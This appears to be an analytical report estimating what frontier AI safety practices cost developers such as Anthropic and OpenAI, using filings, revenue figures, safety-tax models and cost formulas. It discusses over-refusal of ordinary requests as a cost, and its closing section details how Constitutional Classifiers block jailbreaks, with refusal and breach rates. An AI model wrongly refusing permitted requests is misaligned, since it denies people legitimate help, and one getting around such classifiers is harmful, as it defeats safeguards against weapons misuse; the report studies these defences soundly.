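# What frontier AI safety practices cost developers, and whether cost predicts which practices rivals adopt

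## What counts as the cost of a safety practice

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train and sell the most capable AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them take steps to keep their models from doing harm or helping someone else do it. They filter requests, turn some customers away, hold back launches and guard the files that make up a model. A safety practice is a specific, repeatable step of this kind, such as blocking requests for help with growing a pathogen. The term excludes general promises to develop AI responsibly.

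Safety practices take computing power, sales and staff time from fiercely competing companies, so one would expect cheap practices to spread more widely than expensive ones. This is difficult to check, partly because developers publish little about what safety costs them and partly because the answer depends on how "cost" is defined. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and what holds for Anthropic may not hold for a company with different customers.

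### How developers earn money, and why a lead matters

Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a commentary for investors, describes three ways in which Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. The API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, brings in the most revenue. Customers pay for each token (a word or a piece of one) and commit to no minimum. Companies that want guaranteed capacity sign contracts at a fixed rate, and consumers subscribe from $20 a month. Governments also buy access, but Anthropic can lose that business quickly, as its dispute with the Pentagon showed.

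Business customers matter most to Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public.) Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Matching one customer of that size takes more than 400 subscribers at $20 a month, so a practice that irritates corporate buyers can cost Anthropic far more than one that irritates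 the same number of people using the chatbot at home.

Comparing developers is harder because they count sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced a large error to this difference. OpenAI's recent sales, projected over a full year, came to $50 billion, but news outlets had reported $70 billion, which was an attempt to restate those sales by Anthropic's method. If each company refused an identical customer who would have bought through a cloud provider, Anthropic's loss of revenue could look bigger even if both gave up the same profit.

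A lead of a few months is worth a lot in this market, but it does not last. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By late September OpenAI's revenue from businesses had more than doubled in under three months, according to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A customer who pays per token with no minimum can switch to a better or cheaper model without waiting for a contract to expire.

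Safety practices can cost a developer revenue, and Anthropic's third quarter gives an idea of how much is at stake. Revenue rose 45% over three months to $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz still judged this a poor result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed it to customers' dislike of some new Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and trouble over data retention on Anthropic's Fable model. Data retention is a safety practice when a developer keeps prompts and answers to spot misuse. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the slowdown it explains, and most estimates of what safety costs have the same problem.

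### Six kinds of cost

What a developer gives up for a safety practice falls under six headings.

- Computing and latency. A misuse classifier, a model or probe that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, needs computing power of its own. If it uses 5 units for every 100 that the main model uses, the compute overhead is 5%. The user may also wait longer for an answer, and that wait is the latency.
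- Over-refusal. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is toxic, and a filter meant for poisoners blocks the question.
- Forgone revenue. A developer closes the account of a paying customer who breaks its rules, or declines a contract whose terms it finds dangerous.
- Delay. In February 2019 OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and let it out in stages over the rest of the year, an episode that Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recalls.
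- Security friction. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval before touching the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, loses a little time on every occasion.
- Staff time. A developer that lets outside evaluators work inside the company has to brief them, arrange their access and answer their findings.

The cost categories overlap, so it is easy to count the same money twice. For example, if a researcher cancels a subscription because a filter keeps blocking harmless questions, the loss could be counted under both over-refusal and forgone revenue. A delayed launch costs a developer the difference between what the new model would have earned during the delay and what the old model earned in its place. Counting all of the new model's lost sales would overstate the cost, usually by a lot.

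Forgone revenue is the only one of the six for which Anthropic's filing gives a sizable figure. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, as Nolan reported. If the same share held in the first half, that is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than the operating loss for the period. Anthropic collected this money, so the estimate indicates what perfect enforcement might have cost, and it includes both dangerous misuse and lesser breaches. Some of the lost revenue would also have been recovered, because a developer short of computing power can sell a banned customer's capacity to someone else.

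Refusing one customer's terms can also cost a developer sales to other customers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company declined to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Any sales lost this way are part of the cost of the practice, but they are much harder to observe than a cancelled contract.

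### Gross cost, net cost and the cost to the next company

All of these are gross costs, meaning the revenue a developer loses or the spending it adds because of a practice, before counting any benefits. The net cost subtracts benefits such as customers' trust, easier recruiting and avoided incidents, and is negative if they are worth more than the gross cost. Anthropic has reason to think some of its practices have such benefits. It told investors that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to it.

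Anthropic's stock market debut shows little about whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value, because buyers were paying for revenue growth and model quality as well as safety, and a single price cannot separate them. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had presented the coming share sale as a test of that question. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, and the shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

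A developer does not have to break even on every practice. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore defend a practice that costs more than it returns, though the legal form does not determine how much cost they would accept. Mowshowitz thought the company was understating to investors how willing it was to bear real costs for safety.

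Costs can also be one-off or recurring. Designing a classifier is a one-off cost, while running it on every request is a recurring cost that grows with sales. Average and marginal costs differ too. If a security team costs $50 million a year and protects five models, the average cost is $10 million per model, but protecting a sixth might add only $1 million, which is the marginal cost. Marginal cost is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to go one step further, but outsiders usually see something closer to a total or an average, if they see any figure at all.

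The company that starts a safety practice pays for the research, including failed attempts. If it publishes the method, rivals can avoid much of that expense, so the first company's total spending overstates what copying would cost them. That spending can also understate the burden on a rival with lower sales, which has less revenue to cover a fixed cost.

The largest difference in cost may be between adopting a practice alone and adopting it together with competitors. If one developer refuses a customer, that customer can usually buy from another, so the first developer loses the sale to a competitor and the dangerous use may go ahead anyway. If every developer refuses, they all lose the sale and none of them gains on the others. Similarly, a developer that pauses alone gives up part of its lead, while a pause by all developers leaves their order roughly unchanged. Computing costs depend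 less on what others do. A filter needs about the same number of chips whether or not competitors run one, though developers can pass more of the expense on to customers when their competitors bear it too.

Anthropic has used this distinction to explain its own decisions. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a commitment that could have stopped a release. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. About a month later the company delayed a training run by itself, so its view of what it can do alone is evidently not fixed.

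### The safety tax

People who study AI risk use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts for the sake of safety. Money and computing power that go into safety are not available for making the model better. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, uses a formal model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which decides who wins.

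A single tax rate would be misleading if the price of safety changes as the technology improves. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, offers a way to describe the change. For each level of capability, C, there is some level of safety, S, that would avert the danger. Owen Cotton-Barratt measures both by what goes into them, in dollars or months of researchers' time, and the safety tax is then the ratio of the two:

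tax at capability C = S(C) / C

If developers have spent $10 billion on capability and averting the danger takes $1 billion of safety work, the safety tax is 10%. How the tax changes as capability spending grows depends on the kind of problem. Some problems are "once-and-done". Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals and now cost very little to apply. If AI safety were like that, capability spending could grow to $100 billion while the cost of safety stayed at $1 billion, and the tax would fall to 1%. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing because each advance opens new lines of attack. If AI safety were like that, its cost might rise to $10 billion, which would keep the tax at 10%, or to $30 billion, which would raise it to 30%. Many real problems combine a large initial cost with a modest ongoing one.

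Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle. A weak technology needs little protection, and a fully mature one needs only routine safety work because nothing important is left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for safety research as well as the routine work. How hard it is to get everyone to pay depends mostly on the height of the peak, then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to agree on, while one that required spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. Because safety is a matter of degree, Cotton-Barratt also replaces the single curve with a set of curves, one for each level of risk that people are willing to tolerate.

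This scheme is conceptual and contains no data. Cotton-Barratt points out that capability and safety are not really single quantities, and that cumulative spending mixes the upfront cost of research with the marginal cost of applying the results. The scheme also describes the safety spending a technology requires, which may be far more than any developer actually pays. Still, it gives a good reason to date every cost estimate, because a rival that considers a practice a year after the pioneer faces a different price. A filter that was expensive on one generation of models may be cheap on the next, once engineers have improved it, or it may have become inadequate.

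### The hypothesis and the rule for adoption

This report tests the hypothesis that rivals adopt cheap safety practices and pass over costly ones. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the law professors Eyal and Arbel (2025) describe large private rewards for capability and "anemic" investment in safety, an imbalance they want tax policy to correct. If their description is right, a developer will copy the practices that cost it little and leave the rest to others.

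Tech Trenches tells a version of this story about a single company. Anthropic had a binding commitment when the company was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. The sequence suggests a link, but Tech Trenches rightly says it doesn't prove that the rising valuation caused the change, since the competition and the models also changed over those years. Comparing many practices across several developers is a better test, though with around ten practices it cannot be precise. A costly practice that several rivals adopted would count against the hypothesis, as would a cheap one that they ignored.

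Whether cost predicts adoption also depends on which cost is measured. A rival that cares about profit should respond to its own net cost, given what it expects everyone else to do, but outsiders can sometimes estimate only the pioneer's gross cost. A practice with a high gross cost might still spread because it wins customers. That would count against the hypothesis that high gross costs deter adoption, but not the hypothesis that high net costs do.

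Adoption also needs a strict rule, because AI companies announce a great deal. A rival has adopted a practice when public evidence shows that it has put something comparable into operation. A filter that users encounter or a restriction in terms of service already in force counts, but a pledge or an executive's praise for the idea does not. "Comparable" means that the practice addresses the same danger by broadly the same means, so a developer that warns users about biological misuse has not adopted a rival's system for blocking it. A company also does not count as adopting a rival's practice if it had the practice first or built it independently in the same months.

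The rule will miss some adoption. Developers have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, and a company can screen its customers without saying so. A rival may therefore have adopted a practice without any public sign of it. This is more likely for security than for a launch restriction that every customer can see.

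## How outsiders estimate these costs

Little is published about what safety costs, so outsiders estimate it from scattered figures, such as a percentage in a research paper or a revenue figure in a filing. They use six main methods. Each combines a fairly well-known figure with one that is close to a guess, and the result usually depends mostly on the guess.

### Revenue to measure against

The best figures on Anthropic come from the amended S-1 it filed on November 2, 2026. Revenue from July through September was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion the quarter before and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The third-quarter figure replaces the $16.8 billion estimate that circulated in October. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $34.5 billion, more than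 half of it on computing and infrastructure (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*).

Anthropic also gives a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. It was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the same safety cost is about a sixth smaller as a share of the run rate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company also warned of slower growth.

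The public has to rely on leaks for information about OpenAI's finances. The company told investors that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company is still far from profitable. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

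| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, per week | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| The same, per week | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |

Each column is a reasonable basis for judging that company's own costs. Comparing the two columns is less reliable because the companies count sales through partners differently.

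### Computing overhead

For a safeguard that runs on every request, or most of them, the calculation is short:

yearly cost = compute overhead × share of traffic screened × yearly serving cost

Serving cost is what a developer spends on running its models for customers, excluding training. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on serving, a filter with 5% overhead that covers 80% of traffic costs $400 million a year.

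Developers sometimes report the overhead in their own research, though they may have measured it on a test system and changed the filter since. Serving cost is harder to find. Anthropic spent more than $17 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months, but that total covers everything the company does with its chips. It therefore gives only an upper limit on serving cost, which may be far too high.

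The cost of a filter also depends on the price of the extra chips. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. An extra filter that forces the company to buy more capacity at short notice therefore costs more than an estimate based on the average price. If no more chips are available, the filter uses capacity that would have served paying customers. In the example, if each dollar of serving cost supports two dollars of sales, the developer loses $800 million in revenue and saves nothing on chips to offset it.

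### Refused requests

The cost of over-refusal has a similar formula:

lost revenue = over-refusal rate × legitimate requests × revenue per request

If a developer wrongly refuses 0.1% of 10 billion legitimate requests a month, and each would have brought in two cents, it loses $200,000 a month. That loss is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

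Over-refusal rates often come from tests made up of borderline questions that ordinary users seldom ask, so they can overstate the problem. An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate in one field, such as virology. A refusal costs the developer nothing if the user rephrases the question and gets an answer, but if the user cancels, the developer loses all of that user's future purchases. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic $10 million or more over twelve months. Losing one of them would cost more than $800,000 a month, four times the whole loss in the example. An outsider would need to know which customers received the refusals, and only the developer has that information.

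The formula also leaves out the user's loss. For example, blocking an answer worth two cents to the developer might add an afternoon to a biologist's work.

### Delay

A late launch costs the developer the extra profit the new model would have earned over the old one, plus profit from any customers who leave because of the wait:

cost = (weeks late × extra weekly revenue × margin × share never recovered) + (weekly revenue that leaves × margin × weeks it stays away)

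The margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A hypothetical developer with $1 billion in weekly revenue ships a new model six weeks late. The model would have added $200 million a week at a 50% margin. If the developer never recovers those sales, it loses 6 × $200 million × 50%, or $600 million. If it also loses 2% of its existing business for a year, it forgoes $20 million a week for 52 weeks, or another $520 million at the same margin. The total is $1.12 billion, about 2% of the developer's yearly revenue.

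However, some of the demand may only be delayed. A company planning to rewrite its accounting software with the new model can start six weeks late and still buy as many tokens. The developer then loses only the use of the money for those six weeks. At 10% annual interest, getting $600 million six weeks late costs about $7 million.

| What customers do | Lost on new sales | Lost on departures | Total |
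|---|---|---|---|
| All new sales lost, 2% leave for a year | $600 million | $520 million | $1,120 million |
| Half of new sales postponed, 2% leave | about $300 million | $520 million | about $820 million |
| All new sales postponed, 2% leave | $7 million | $520 million | $527 million |
| All new sales postponed, nobody leaves | $7 million | $0 | $7 million |

The highest estimate is about 160 times the lowest, even though the launch date, price and model are the same in every row. Each 1% of existing business that leaves for a year costs $260 million, so losing just 2.3% would match the entire loss on new sales.

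Whether a delayed model recovers its lost sales depends partly on when its successor launches. If the successor still launches on its original date, the delayed model has six fewer weeks on the market, and most of those sales are probably gone. If the successor also slips by six weeks, the model sells for as long as originally planned, and much of the loss disappears, at least until a rival launches something better. Some uses can't be postponed, such as a customer service bot answering that week's questions.

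To estimate how long a safety practice delayed a launch, an outsider needs to know when the developer would otherwise have launched, and companies seldom announce that date. The most common mistake is to count from the day the model finished training, which ignores the time that testing and finding enough chips would have taken anyway.

### Staff time

People who run evaluations, guard model weights or write safety reports cost money even when customers never notice their work:

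yearly cost = people × share of time on the practice × full cost per person

If forty people each cost a developer $1 million a year and spend half their time on a practice, the practice costs $20 million a year in staff. The cost per person includes stock, benefits and equipment as well as salary. Outsiders can find rough headcounts in job advertisements, staff profiles and the author lists of papers, and pay ranges in the same advertisements.

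Job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. A security engineer protects both the company's trade secrets and its model weights, and a researcher who makes a model follow instructions better improves both the product and its safety. Stock-based pay also complicates estimates, because the stock's value can multiply after the company grants it. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, but an adjusted operating margin of 15% after excluding stock-based pay and charges for a program that matches employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

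Even when estimated generously, staff costs tend to be small relative to revenue. The $20 million in the example is about 0.025% of Anthropic's run rate. A developer may lose more by keeping scarce researchers from working on its next model, and pay figures don't measure that loss.

### Share prices

An event study estimates what investors think a piece of news is worth, by comparing a share's movement on the day with the movement one would have expected:

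abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

change in value = abnormal return × company's market value before the news

Here *a* is the share's usual daily drift and *b* is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5. If the market rises 1% and the share rises 4%, the abnormal return is 2.5%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $37.5 billion.

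The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from an earlier period of trading, called the estimation window, which usually lasts several months or more. The analyst also uses this window to measure how much the share price moves on days without important news. The news must be a surprise, and nothing else important should happen to the company at the same time, because the analyst attributes any unusual movement in the share price that day to the one event.

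Anthropic's shares don't yet meet these conditions. They began trading on November 19, 2026, which left only six trading days before November 30, when the shares rose as the company announced a delay to its next training run. Six days are too few to show how the share price normally moves with the market, and these days were unusual. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the final offer price, while US indexes hit seven-month lows.

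Even with more share-price history, an event study could not detect the direct cost of a six-week delay, though it could detect a change in what investors believe about Anthropic's long-term prospects. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 3%, one day's abnormal return has to reach about 6% to be clearly distinguishable from noise. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and 6% of the lower figure is $90 billion. The delay in the invented example costs $1.12 billion, or 0.07% of the lower figure.

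Before the listing, people watched prediction markets instead. Mowshowitz noted that these markets implied Anthropic's value had fallen only about 4% on the news of slower third-quarter growth, and thought the fall was small because traders already knew about the company's difficulties. A safety decision that leaks in advance will likewise have a smaller effect on prices when it is announced, however much it costs.

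### Before and after

When a developer adds a safeguard or relaxes one, outsiders can compare sales on either side of the change. The better version also uses a group of customers whom the change did not affect:

effect = change among affected customers − change among comparison customers

Suppose a developer drops a restriction on one product, and monthly spending by the affected customers rises from $100 million to $112 million. Spending by similar customers who never faced the restriction rises from $100 million to $109 million. The restriction was therefore costing the developer about $3 million a month, since the other $9 million of the increase would have happened anyway.

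Outsiders almost never have figures for separate groups of customers, so they compare company totals, which can mislead badly. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Had it grown 144% again, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion, or $11 billion more than it was. Safety can't plausibly explain the whole difference. Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million. Some customers also disliked the new models, and no company can keep growing 144% a quarter for long.

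Anthropic customers who use a model without the safeguard would be a better comparison than OpenAI, even though OpenAI sells similar products and grew nearly 50% in the same quarter. A customer who leaves Anthropic may well go to OpenAI, which lowers one company's sales and raises the other's, so the gap between their sales counts that customer twice.

Outsiders can often estimate a safeguard's cost more accurately when a developer relaxes it than when the developer adds it. Developers tend to add safeguards when they launch a new model, which makes it hard to separate the safeguard's effect on sales from the effects of other changes. They can relax one on a model already on sale, as Anthropic did when it reversed a rule on data retention. But companies are most likely to relax the rules that customers complain about most, so these cases make safeguards in general look more expensive than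 they are. Customers who left may also not return, in which case the rise in sales after the change understates what the rule cost.

### What a securities filing has to disclose

US law requires a company selling shares to the public to provide financial statements, describe its main risks and discuss known trends that could affect its results. The company has a strong reason to get its figures right, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements that are material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. But the government does not vouch for the figures, and Anthropic stated on the cover of its filing that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not passed judgment on the document's accuracy. The third-quarter figures were also unaudited.

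None of these rules requires a separate line for safety spending. A safety team that cost $50 million would account for about 0.15% of Anthropic's expenses for the first nine months of 2026, so the company could include it in a larger category without misleading anyone about its finances. Outsiders can therefore rely on a filing for revenue, losses and total spending on computing, but it is a poor source for the cost of a particular safeguard.

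It can still reveal safety news. In its first amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Investors learned that a safety rule might soon affect the business, but not how much it might cost.

Warnings like these are weak evidence that a cost is large. They show that Anthropic's lawyers thought the cost was possible, but a warning is very easy to add and helps protect the company if the harm occurs. Nolan noted that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote so much about dangers to shareholders and so little about dangers to everyone else.

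### Statements to critics, recruits and investors

Outside its filings, Anthropic describes safety as expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026). As evidence, he linked to a list posted on X on October 21 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI.

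*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the nine items on the list. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law SB 53, applied very strict biology filters, delayed its Mythos models, published an essay on AI policy, clashed with the Pentagon, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, issued long safety reports, and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Only some of these are safety practices. Lobbying for a law may lose a company political goodwill, and giving away stock costs its shareholders money, but neither adds a safeguard to a model.

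Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions came at substantial cost, but suspected that Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. Such reasons affect any estimate of what safety cost. If a developer has too few chips to offer a new model to everyone, holding it back for safety costs much less than the value of the missing sales, since the company could not have made all of them anyway.

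Amodei also picked the items to answer a critic, Calvin, whose own list included huge deals for computing power and the dropping of unilateral commitments to slow down. Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy change was necessary for flexibility. The two lists help identify decisions to examine, but adding up the items on either one would not give the cost of safety at Anthropic.

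Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The filing doesn't contradict Amodei's list, because a company can make real sacrifices and say little about them to investors. The difference in emphasis is what one would expect, since critics want proof that Anthropic gives something up and prospective shareholders would rather hear that it won't give up too much.

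Companies have different incentives when they describe their costs to other audiences. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and believes this leads rivals to adopt it. A reputation for costly principles therefore helps the company hire. The November essay also proposed a federal law, and legislators may listen more readily to a company that has already borne some of the burden. A company seeking relief in court has reason to present its losses as large, although lying in sworn estimates, such as those in the Pentagon dispute, carries penalties.

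A developer's statement deserves more weight when it doesn't suit its audience. Anthropic discussed the data retention problem with its Fable model in a document meant to sell shares. Amodei conceded to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled three of the criticized episodes better. In a February podcast interview, he also acknowledged that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

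Dates and quantities are even more useful, because outsiders can calculate with them. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. Those dates are a starting point for the number of weeks in the delay calculation. Amodei estimated the cost as "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which outsiders can't convert to dollars without knowing what a month of lead is worth.

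## The computing cost of misuse classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that the filters added about a quarter to the computing the model itself used, and in January 2026 that this had fallen to about 1%.

### How the filters work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added a defence outside the model. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

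Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained only for this job. The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of what users may and may not ask about. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, staff edit the list and generate new samples instead of collecting examples by hand.

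A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The researchers built the first prototype mainly to stop attacks, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It held up well through thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but Anthropic conceded that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

### What 23.7% measured

The next version used smaller classifiers, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues put its compute overhead at 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. With a sample of that size, the true increase could be zero or noticeably larger than 0.38 points.

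This version screened only for chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%.

The 23.7% is a ratio of prices, and nobody metered any chips to get it. The researchers took 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, and priced them at the rates Anthropic charged customers:

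overhead = price of running the classifiers on the exchange / price of the exchange itself

Anthropic's list prices around that time were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku. At those rates, an average Sonnet exchange costs 6.7 cents, of which 5.8 cents is for reading the input. The classifiers read the same text for 1.6 cents, about 24% of the cost of the exchange. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, so the same calculation gives an overhead of roughly 89%.

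Prices include profit, so the true computing overhead was below 23.7% if Anthropic earned a higher profit margin on Haiku than on Sonnet, and above 23.7% if it earned a lower one.

### Probes and cascades

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from scratch, even though the main model has already done so. As the main model handles each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations.

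*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes, which reuse the main model's computation, with separate classifiers of several sizes at spotting requests about biological weapons. Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret, so the researchers gave illustrative figures for the computing that methods of this kind need. They put a probe at 0.1% of the main model's computing, and the better probes outperformed a separate classifier that used 2% but not one that used 9%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, at an illustrative 4.25%, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%. The attacks in the test data had targeted other classifiers, so the study couldn't show how well the methods that reuse computation would withstand attacks aimed at them.

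The other saving comes from a cascade, in which a light screen checks every request and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Suppose the main model costs 1 unit per request and handles N requests. The light screen costs c₁ per request and sees all of them, which comes to N × c₁. It passes on a share f, and the expensive classifier costs c₂ for each of those, which adds f × N × c₂. Dividing the total by N gives the cost per request:

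blended overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose a probe that screens every request adds 0.1% to compute, and a classifier that would add 25% if run on all traffic checks only the 5% that the probe passes on. The total overhead of this cascade is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. The cascade uses less compute than running the classifier on everything whenever c₁ < (1 − f) × c₂, where c₁ is the probe's overhead, c₂ is the classifier's overhead on all traffic, and f is the fraction of traffic passed on. The probe's overhead matters a great deal because the probe runs on every request. If it were 9%, the cascade's total overhead would be 10.25%.

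A cascade can also reduce wrongful refusals. The light screen can flag requests liberally, because a false alarm only sends the request to the heavier classifier for a second check. The danger is that the light screen will pass a harmful request, which the heavier classifier then never checks.

### The January 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reached the low-compute version in three steps. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a small language model in front of it as a light screen. The screen used about a third as much compute per request as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so by the formula it should account for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total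 compute, which is also the figure the researchers report.

Finally, they replaced that screen with a probe. They estimated that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined both scores to reach a verdict.

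| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious breaches per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious breach here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last system's rate is based on one breach in about 198,000 attack queries, so its lead over the two middle systems is uncertain.

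Anthropic's researchers advertise a 40-fold reduction in computing cost. In the table, 150 divided by 3.5 is about 43, so their baseline is the single classifier for the whole exchange, which uses the most computing of the four designs. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older system and 8-fold compared with the first cascade.

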